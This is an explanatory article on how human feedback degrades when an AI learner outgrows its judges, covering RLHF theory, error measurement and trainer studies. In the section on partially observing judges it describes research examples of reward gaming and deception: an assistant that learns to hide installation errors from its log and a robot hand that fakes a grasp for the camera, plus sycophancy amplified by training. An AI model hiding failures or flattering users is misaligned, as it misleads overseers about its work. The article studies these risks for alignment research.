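# How human feedback degrades once the learner outperforms its teacher

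## Human feedback as a training signal, and how its errors are measured

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give an AI system about the quality of its behaviour, such as a button press for "good" or "bad", a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use it to train systems on tasks for which nobody can write a formula for success, like summarising a document fairly or giving sensible advice. The system being trained is the *learner*, and the person giving the feedback is the *teacher*. Some learners come to outperform their teachers. The feedback may then become rarer, stricter or less accurate, and each of these changes affects what the learner learns next.

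Most such systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. At each step the learner finds itself in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did. Its *policy* is its current rule for choosing actions, written as the probability π(y|x) of taking action y in state x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines the goal as a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the Atari video game Bowling, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are to move up, move down, bowl or do nothing, and the number of falling pins can serve as the reward. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply, but there is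 no built-in score, so people have to supply the reward.

### Praise, blame and comparison

People can give feedback by praising or blaming single actions as they happen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used this method to train learners to play the Atari game Bowling. A person watched the learner play and sent signals of approval or disapproval. A neural network learned to predict the signal each action would bring in each state, and the learner chose the action with the highest predicted signal. Because people need a moment to react, the system credited each signal to actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

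The other common form of feedback is comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people were more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them. They used the answers to train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour, so that the clip people preferred tends to score higher. The Bradley-Terry formulaLinks the gap between two scores to a probability of preference. The learner then trained on the reward model's scores, and people had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

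Liu and colleagues describe three stages of the procedure for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Next they collect comparisons between the model's own answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they train the model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying far from where it started, because a model that optimises an imperfect reward model too hard will exploit the reward model's flaws. Besides comparisons, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists demonstrations, scores, and ratings such as "good", "okay" and "bad" as kinds of feedback.

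Teachers have to keep giving feedback as the learner changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered every comparison early in training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes worked out how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, which could lead to endlessly repeating rallies. As the learner improves, the teacher may end up judging behaviour better than their own.

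### Doing, demonstrating and judging

Whether it is a problem for a learner to outperform its teacher depends on which of the teacher's abilities it has surpassed. Doing a task, demonstrating it and judging the result are separate skills. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, though they had hired contractors for most of their other tasks. A gymnast who can do a backflip cannot easily demonstrate one in a body with a single leg and motors for joints, but almost anybody can recognise one.

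A system that learns by imitating human demonstrations typically performs no better than the demonstrators, as Warnell and colleagues note. Training on human judgements instead can produce a learner that surpasses its teachers, as happened in their Bowling experiment. Nine trainers each played two games and then, after some practice at giving feedback, trained a learner for 15 minutes. Six of the nine produced a learner that outplayed them. The researchers noticed that trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before sending feedback. This explains much of the result, because trainers could still judge a ball by counting fallen pins after the learner had become the better player.

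Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, because someone who cannot work out the answer has no easier way of checking someone else's. They reply that the judge can also demand an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That is plausible for a proof, but less obviously so for a long argument whose author knows far more than the reader.

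It also matters whether the teacher judges each action or only the final result. Leike and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it changed the course of the game. A teacher who rated every move would presumably have marked it down, while one who reported only who won would have rewarded it.

### Four ways in which feedback can change

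A learner that is approaching the behaviour its teacher wants is easily confused with one that does better than its teacher can do or judge. Someone training a robot to follow a marked path knows exactly what success looks like, and still knows it as the robot improves. Someone grading a mathematical argument they cannot follow lacks this knowledge. Feedback can change in both cases, but for different reasons.

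Praise may become rarer as the learner improves. A trainer who at first praised every correct turn stops once the turns are reliably correct. Or the standard may shift, so that a turn that delighted the trainer on the first day earns nothing on the fifth, because the trainer now compares it with what the robot usually does. Feedback on an action is *policy-dependent* if it changes with how well the learner has been behaving. Even a teacher with flawless judgement can give such feedback, and it can mislead a learner whose design assumes otherwise. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), TAMER, the method that Deep TAMER extends, is designed for feedback that does not depend on the policy, so it does not support a strategy in which praise tapers off as the learner improves.

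A *judge* is whoever decides whether an answer or behaviour is good. The judge may make more *random errors*, which are as likely to favour one answer as the other, or may make *systematic errors*, which reliably favour the same kind of wrong answer.

Suppose that a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one 1,000 times and, through random slips of attention, picks the wrong one 300 times. Right answers still win 700 to 300, and more labels make that pattern clearer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Now suppose instead that all 300 mistakes involve wrong answers with an impressive but irrelevant citation. With more labels, the reward model more consistently gives such citations high scores. The learner then produces more of them, and the judge's error rate rises above 30%.

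### Ground truth when the judge is the weaker party

To count a judge's errors, researchers need *ground truth*, the correct verdict from a source other than that judge. A judge who knows less than the learner will not supply it by checking more carefully.

The most common way to measure a judge's errors is to use an answer key that the judge never sees. Christiano and colleagues took games and simulated robots that already had a scoring rule, hid the rule from the learner, trained it only on human comparisons of video clips, and then checked its score. They also simulated a perfect judge, who always preferred the clip with the higher hidden score. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the perfect judge's to equally useful. On one task, a four-legged walker, human feedback beat the perfect judge, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips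 in which the robot stood upright. A judge who disagrees with the key may therefore be giving the learner better guidance than the key does. A key can also include things the judge cannot see. The original scoring rules penalised large forces in the robots' joints, which are not visible in a video, so the researchers removed those penalties.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI models judge the work of stronger AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A puzzle answer is unambiguously right if it exactly matches a hidden grid. Programs are graded by a set of tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests are not thorough. The researchers chose a collection with reworked tests partly because fewer wrong programs passed them. Most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either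 too easy for current models or noisily labelled. A more fundamental limit is that answer keys exist only for tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically. Elasky and colleagues treat the extension of their results from code and puzzles to creative writing or experimental design as a hypothesis that their data do not test.

Researchers can also weaken the judge on purpose by withholding information. In a series of reading-comprehension experiments, the judge had to settle a question about a passage without seeing it, while the AI systems advising the judge had the full text. The answers are easy to verify, since anyone with the passage can check them. But missing information affects judging differently from missing skill, and a judge of a very capable system may lack the skill to follow what they are shown. Elasky and colleagues report that the benefit of having AI systems argue both sides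 weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from quoting evidence rather than from better checking.

Planted errors test judges' skill more directly. A researcher inserts a known mistake into a correct answer and counts how many judges find it. Mixing in unaltered answers shows how often judges raise false alarms. The catch rate covers only the kinds of mistakes the researcher thought to plant. A strong model may make subtler ones, and after training on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people miss.

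A later outcome sometimes shows whether feedback was right, such as when a forecast comes true or a program crashes. Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they can expose errors that no expert noticed at the time. But they may take years to arrive, and because one good outcome can be luck, this method needs many cases. It also can't test advice that nobody follows, since that advice produces no outcome.

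Mathematics offers a stronger guarantee, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, about 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of machine checks, all of which finished without errors on 21 November.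 The proof could be certified without waiting for Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, which was far from finished at that point. The guide's 22 November version has 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

People still have to read the statement being proved, however. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI published with Lean code, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). The checker is also software and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's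 developers have responded by adding checkers, including one with a formal proof that it is consistent. These problems are manageable, but a larger limitation is that very little of what people ask AI systems to do is proving theorems.

For tasks that have no answer key, researchers can use *sandwiching*, a design that Elasky and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model sits between two groups of people, one that knows less than it does about the subject and one that knows more. The less expert group tries to judge or train the model, with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the experts then check the result. For instance, people who cannot program might oversee a model that writes code, and software engineers would check the result. If the novices' verdicts come to match the experts', the help worked. The researchers must keep their own knowledge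 of the subject out of the procedure so that it doesn't help the novices. The experts' mistakes carry over into the results, and the method needs experts who still know more than the model. Where no such people exist, researchers can only extrapolate from tasks where they do.

### Error rates and agreement

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, is a misleading measure of a judge when the learner keeps improving, because it can rise without the judge getting any better. If the learner gets 60 answers in 100 right, a judge who approves everything is 60% accurate. If the learner improves to 95, the same judge becomes 95% accurate.

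The *false positive rate* avoids this problem. A false positive is the approval of a wrong answer, and the rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. For the judge who approves everything, it is 100% in both cases. It is also the figure that matters most for training because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, a false positive teaches the learner that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

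Without ground truth, researchers often measure *inter-annotator agreement* instead, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same case, sometimes corrected for the matches that guessing would produce. Low agreement limits how accurate the judges can be on average. If two judges disagree about a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong, so two judges who agree on 70% of such questions cannot average more than 85% accuracy, even if they are right every time they agree.

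High agreement among judges does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose three hurried judges compare two answers to a question about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. All three prefer the answer that the price returns to where it started, although the correct answer is that it ends 4% lower (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Their accuracy is zero despite their perfect agreement. A reward model trained on their judgments would predict their preferences very well and would reward the wrong answer.

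Strong language models used as judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to 2023 work cited by Elasky and colleagues. But the same work found that these judges favour answers because of where they appear, because they are long, or because the judging model wrote them itself.

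## What theory predicts when a teacher misjudges a stronger learner

A teacher who makes mistakes can still train a learner that outperforms them, because judging a result is often easier than producing it and random errors cancel out over many judgements. But theory predicts that training will amplify systematic errors, which do not cancel out.

### How a learner can surpass its teacher

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which was easy to judge but hard to describe or demonstrate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips. The robot trained on that formula did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons. The comparisons also took less of the researchers' time, because the robot worked out the movement itself over about 70 hours of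 simulated practice.

In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed at this, because the score has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, which people can count when they watch a clip.

A good judge can make a weak learner much more successful. Suppose that a proof has 20 steps and that a learner gets any given step right one time in ten. Working alone, it will practically never finish. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the learner gets 50 tries at each, the chance of getting stuck at a given step is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the learner completes the proof about 90% of the time. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses setups like this, in which a correct checker, possibly a human expert, guides weak generators.

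But the checker has to catch nearly every wrong step. The learner proposes nine wrong steps for every right one, so if this checker approved 5% of wrong steps, 31% of the steps it approved would be wrong. The chance of a fully correct proof would fall below one in a thousand.

If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. A model trained on their answers can likewise outperform the best of them, which *Transcendence* (2024) calls "transcendence." A model that reproduces the experts' mix of answers may never do this, even with unlimited data. It does better if it nearly always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If all five people share a misconception,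 the vote is no better than one person's answer.

### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano's team turned comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Judges have a 50% chance of preferring A to B when the two have equal scores, and a 73% chance when A's score is 1 higher. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training reverses the calculation, so if judges prefer A with probability p, the inferred gap between A's score and B's is ln(p/(1 − p)).

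Suppose A is the better answer and judges pick it 60% of the time. The inferred gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is small but has the right sign. If 60% of n comparisons favour A, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.24/n) either side of 60%, and it excludes 50% once n reaches about 93. If judges pick A only 55% of the time, it takes about 381 comparisons to exclude 50%, and at 51% it takes about 9,600. Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

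These figures are on the low side. Someone who collects 93 comparisons from such judges has only an even chance of a conclusive result, because the observed share will fall below 60% about half the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates that a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires about 263 comparisons from judges who are right 60% of the time, and 1,052 from judges who are right 55% of the time. Even these figures assume that the judgements are independent. Close calls are also common. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, Lee found that 17.6% of chatbot pairs with at least 200 votes were within ten percentage points of an even split. For a similar collection of code comparisons, the figure was 41%.

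If a learner's answers become too subtle for its judges, and the judges guess more often as a result, learning is slower and takes more feedback, but the learner still improves.

If the judges pick the better answer only 45% of the time, the inferred reward gap between the better and worse answers is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score. This result becomes statistically significant after about 381 comparisons, and more data only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

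Allowing for random error does not correct this problem. If the reward model assumes, as Christiano's did, that 10% of answers are random, the estimated gap changes from 0.41 to 0.45 when judges are right 60% of the time, and from −0.20 to −0.22 when they are right 45% of the time. Removing the noise makes the systematic error slightly more pronounced.

A large pool of judges does not necessarily dilute the errors of a biased minority. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the shared bias of raters who work in distress can survive averaging. Suppose that 70% of judges pick the right answer 65% of the time, while the other 30% share a misconception and pick it 10% of the time. The right answer then wins only 48.5% of comparisons, so the minority has reversed the reward so that it favors the wrong answer.

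### What optimisation adds

The penalty that keeps an RLHF learner close to its starting point, the *reference policy*, is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the policy with the highest expected reward once this penalty is subtracted:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

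Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation rewrites the objective so that the learner can affect only the KL divergence between its policy and π*, which is smallest when the two are identical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how developers can use the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. This does not remove the judges' errors, because the comparisons still contain them.

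If the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and A is better, the formula puts the odds of A after training at exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Since the reward gap is the logarithm of the judges' odds, training raises those odds to the power of 1/β. With β = 0.1, odds of 60 to 40 are raised to the tenth power and become about 58 to 1, so the learner gives the better answer 98% of the time.

| Judges pick the better answer | Inferred reward gap | Comparisons needed to rule out 50% | Learner gives the better answer (β = 0.1) |
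|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 93 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 381 | 88% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 9,600 | 60% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 381 | 12% |

With β = 1, the learner would only reproduce its judges' preferences, giving the better answer 60% of the time if they prefer it 60% of the time, and 45% of the time if they prefer it 45% of the time. With β = 0.05, it would give the better answer 99.97% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. The optimisation that lets a learner surpass mediocre judges also makes it worse than judges who slightly favour the wrong answer.

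A good average can conceal such a bias. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On four questions in five, judges pick the right answer 90% of the time. On the fifth, a common misconception misleads them and they pick it 40% of the time, so their average accuracy is 80%. After training with β = 0.1, the learner is almost always right on the first four questions and right 2% of the time on the fifth. Its accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but nearly all its remaining mistakes are ones that the judges prefer to the right answer. When the same judges compare one of these mistakes with the right answer, they choose correctly only 40% of the time, because training has removed the mistakes they could catch.

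These calculations assume that the reward model fits the judges' preferences exactly, the optimiser finds the best policy, and there are only two answers to choose between. They also assume that the judges' standards stay fixed, which would not be true if judges rated each action by its *advantage*, or how much better it is than what the learner usually does. The results depend heavily on the even start. If the reference policy already gives the better answer 99% of the time, judges who are right 45% of the time lower that to 93%, rather than the 12% reached from an even start.

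Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that optimisation increases sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, exactly when such agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's answers. The change is proportional to the reference policy's chance of agreeing times its chance of not agreeing, so a model that hardly ever agreed with false beliefs before optimisation is barely affected. Because the strength of judges' preferences also matters, judges can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing a sycophantic reward, if they reject it overwhelmingly in a few.

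Publicly available reward models showed this bias on roughly 30 to 40% of the factual questions tested, in which the user pushes a wrong answer. On those questions, 64 replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than 64 that corrected the mistake. Having a model generate more replies and keep the highest-scoring one made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

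A few very large errors in a reward model can do harm even when its errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer, because optimisation favours the rare answers whose scores are far too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a KL penalty. If extreme errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy more useful. Extreme errors appeared to be this rare in the reward models they measured.

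### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even careful, knowledgeable judges can make systematic errors because they see only part of what the learner did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a judge who sees a log or a video, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore trains the learner to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge (J_obs in the paper) instead of how good it is (J).

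Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another policy, if it makes the judge overestimate its behaviour by more on average and also looks better to the judge overall. It shows *overjustification*, relative to another policy, if it makes the judge underestimate its behaviour by less on average but performs worse in reality. An overjustifying policy gives the judge useful information but sacrifices too much performance to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

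The main theorem assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the judge. Suppose the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. This follows because a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the judge's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best one while being worse must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate or both. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and "deceptive" does not imply any intent on the learner's part.

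Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI assistant that has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log, but people dislike hidden failures and deduct extra points for them. If the extra deduction is 5 points and installation works half the time, an attempt averages 2.5 points with errors visible and 0 with errors suppressed.

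The judge, however, sees only the log. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. The judge then values such a log at −2 points, so the attempt with errors suppressed looks worth 4, and RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. With these numbers, the assistant would stop hiding them only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. In simulated training runs, the learner's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

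Their example of overjustification involves installing NumPy, a Python library. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and the standard log mentions only failures. The assistant can request a detailed log that proves success, but people would rather not read it, so suppose a success with that log is worth 1 point less. If installation works 90% of the time, the best policy is to use the standard log, which averages 4.4 points against 3.5 for the detailed one. But a judge who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of meaning success values it at 2.5 points. To that judge, using the standard log appears to average only 2.15 points, less than the detailed log's 3.5, so the assistant learns to produce the detailed log.

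No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure. For example, a judge who believes there is an 80% chance that a silent log means NumPy was installed values that log at 4 points, and the assistant can earn those points without installing NumPy.

OpenAI had already described a similar case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) extends the model of Lang and colleagues to judges who lack the time or capacity to assess everything a learner did. This matters because a more capable learner can take on longer tasks, and the judge will presumably check a smaller share of the work.

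A judge who sees everything can still give bad feedback by underrating the learner. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. The short road is better for an excellent driver and disastrous for a poor one. A judge who doesn't realise how well the car drives will prefer the detour, and the car will learn to be needlessly cautious. A judge who overrates the car makes the opposite and more dangerous mistake of preferring the cliff road for a poor driver. In a study with human participants, they found that changing people's beliefs about the learner's abilities changed their preferences.

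### What would count against the pessimistic prediction

The pessimistic prediction is that as learners become more capable, their judges' systematic errors will come to dominate, so further training will earn more approval but produce worse answers. This requires judges to pick the better answer less than 50% of the time on particular kinds of comparison. A learner surpassing its teacher is not enough, as the backflips show. The prediction would be much weaker if judges stayed above 50% even on the answers a highly trained learner gives. High average accuracy on older, weaker answers would not show that they do.

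The learner may also fail to pick up its judges' errors. For a model that already knows a lot about a subject, "give the correct answer" may be a simpler rule to learn than "give the correct answer, except where this judge is confused". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a similar argument and cites experiments in which strong models corrected some of their weaker supervisors' errors. This cannot happen in the worked examples above, because their reward model reproduces the judges' preferences exactly.

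*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which reports the best-known experiments of this kind, warns that a strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor's systematic errors if they are easy to learn. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy sometimes peaked early in training and then declined. Developers would need the ground truth to stop at the peak, but they lack it when the learner is better than its judges.

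Finally, the theory treats judges as fixed, but real ones can learn. OpenAI dealt with the deceptive robot hand by adding thick white lines to the video, which made depth easier to judge. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true performance are the same for a judge who knows the learner's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Nobody meets that standard, but occasional thorough audits could bring judges closer to it. Developers could also get the learner to model its judge's beliefs, though *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) concedes that nobody can specify those beliefs precisely.

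The most direct test of the pessimistic prediction is to train a model on the approval of a weaker judge with known systematic errors, and to measure both the judge's approval and the model's accuracy as training continues. If both kept rising, even on the questions the judge tends to get wrong, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

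## How people change their feedback as an agent improves

The calculations above hold the teacher's standards fixed, but real trainers adjust their feedback to the agent's performance. They often give less feedback as the agent improves, and they may scold it for a step they would have praised when it was worse. Possible explanations are that the trainer is satisfied, tired, bored or harder to please.

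### Cobot's silent users

The longest study of this kind took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people chat and act by typing commands. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes Cobot, a software agent in one of the busiest public rooms that chose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could raise a topic, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, start a "roll call" (a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a statement joins in) or keep quiet. Users could reward or punish it with explicit commands, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild punishment. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions using a mixture of the policies of the users present.

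In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, while one, "User M", responded to 594. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. "User S", who responded to 69 actions, preferred comments on the room. Cobot's policy for S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. When M or S came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person liked.

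Cobot's average reward fell over time, though a successful learner would normally earn more. Users also gave less feedback in total, counting both rewards and punishments, so they weren't just becoming more critical. This happened even with M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that novelty wears off. LambdaMOO's users value new things, and a feature that excites them at first may later irritate them. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding its correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake. Isbell and colleagues consider M and S strong evidence for the second explanation.

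It is hard to argue that M had turned against roll calls, because punishing them would have pushed Cobot's policy away from them. But people can lose interest without complaining. M may have stopped rewarding roll calls because Cobot had already learned M's preference, or because M no longer cared what Cobot did, and the record would look the same either way. A second Cobot that never learned would have shown how much feedback declines even without learning, but Isbell and colleagues had only one, and they thought it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in that community.

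### Trainers who gave more feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) also expected feedback to decline. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error, and trainers could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. The trainers continued for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone.

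Trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session, by which point many were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, they said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie, the agent, didn't react to it immediately.

Trainers also abandoned feedback that had no effect. They could attach a reward to a particular object, such as the mixing bowl, but the learning algorithm treated it like any other reward, as feedback on what Sophie had just done. Many tried this at first and later stopped because it "did not seem to be working". Fifteen of the 18 had rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next.

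About 70% of rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so frequent praise is weak evidence that a learner is doing well. Some trainers said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement.

These results can be reconciled with Cobot's. Sophie's trainers increased their feedback during a single session, while there was still a lot to teach, whereas M and S reduced theirs over several months as Cobot came to match their preferences. The same trainer might well do both, giving more feedback when progress is visible and less when little remains to be learned.

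### Praise as a message

If a teacher uses praise to show a learner which action is correct, there is less reason to repeat it once the learner knows. But if the praise is an incentive, like a wage, the learner may stop working when it ends. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) devised a task that distinguishes between these two uses.

A virtual dog has to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. After each step, the trainer responds on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. If the trainer praises every correct step and scolds the dog for entering the garden, a dog that treats the feedback as information will learn the route. A dog that maximizes reward may never enter the house, because it can earn more by going back through the garden, taking a scolding and collecting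 the praise for the path again. This loop is a *positive reward cycle*, which a trainer who meant praise as an incentive would want to avoid.

Of 39 people who gave feedback on isolated steps by 24 different dogs, 36 created a positive reward cycle. A dog that followed the longest loop would have gained an average of 1.2 points per lap, more than the value of the treats.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". Ho and colleagues had scripted the dog to move randomly at first and perfectly by day six. As it improved, praise for correct steps declined but did not disappear, and the 2015 paper suggests that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer version in which 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven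 consecutive days. Praise for the steps leading up to the house fell by about 0.05 points a day but still averaged 0.43 on day 12, only slightly below the point marked as ordinary praise. The interface asked for a response to every step, so trainers who might have ignored Cobot still had to choose "do nothing".

The 2019 paper also describes three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learners actually learned from the feedback. Some treated it as information about the correct action, and people successfully taught them the whole task. Others treated it as a reward to maximise. They learned to stay on the path, but then kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. The trainers didn't withdraw this praise any faster than they did with the other learners. In one experiment they gave slightly more of it to the learners that were best at exploiting it.

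People can therefore respond to how well a learner is doing without understanding how it learns. Sophie's trainers worked out that object rewards were useless, but it is harder to work out that one's own praise is causing the problem.

The idea that praise is information explains why people create these cycles, but not, by itself, why praise declines. A simple learner like the one Ho and colleagues modelled in 2015 treats each reward as a sign that an action was correct, and that action is just as correct on day eight as on day three. Ho and colleagues suggest extending the model to include what the teacher thinks the learner already knows.

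### The same step after a different past

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether a learner's past behaviour changes how people judge what it does next. People trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as quickly as possible without crossing certain green squares. The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

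In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. Trainers rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50, where zero meant "do nothing".

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Prediction if feedback reflected only improvement or decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative, and the lowest of the three |

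People who had seen bad behaviour gave significantly different feedback from the other two groups, although all three groups were judging the same step. If people judged by a fixed standard, their feedback would not have differed. Fatigue cannot explain the difference either, because all three groups had already trained their dogs for two rounds.

But the results don't fit the idea that trainers only compare a step with what the dog did before. COACH, the learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues introduce in the same paper, treats feedback as a measure of an action's advantage:

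A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from state s. If a dog always takes the roundabout step, Q and V are equal and the advantage is zero. Trainers who saw an alright dog repeat itself should therefore have given feedback of about zero, but they gave −18.3, significantly below zero. The good dog that got worse should have received the harshest feedback, but its average was milder than the alright dog's, though not significantly.

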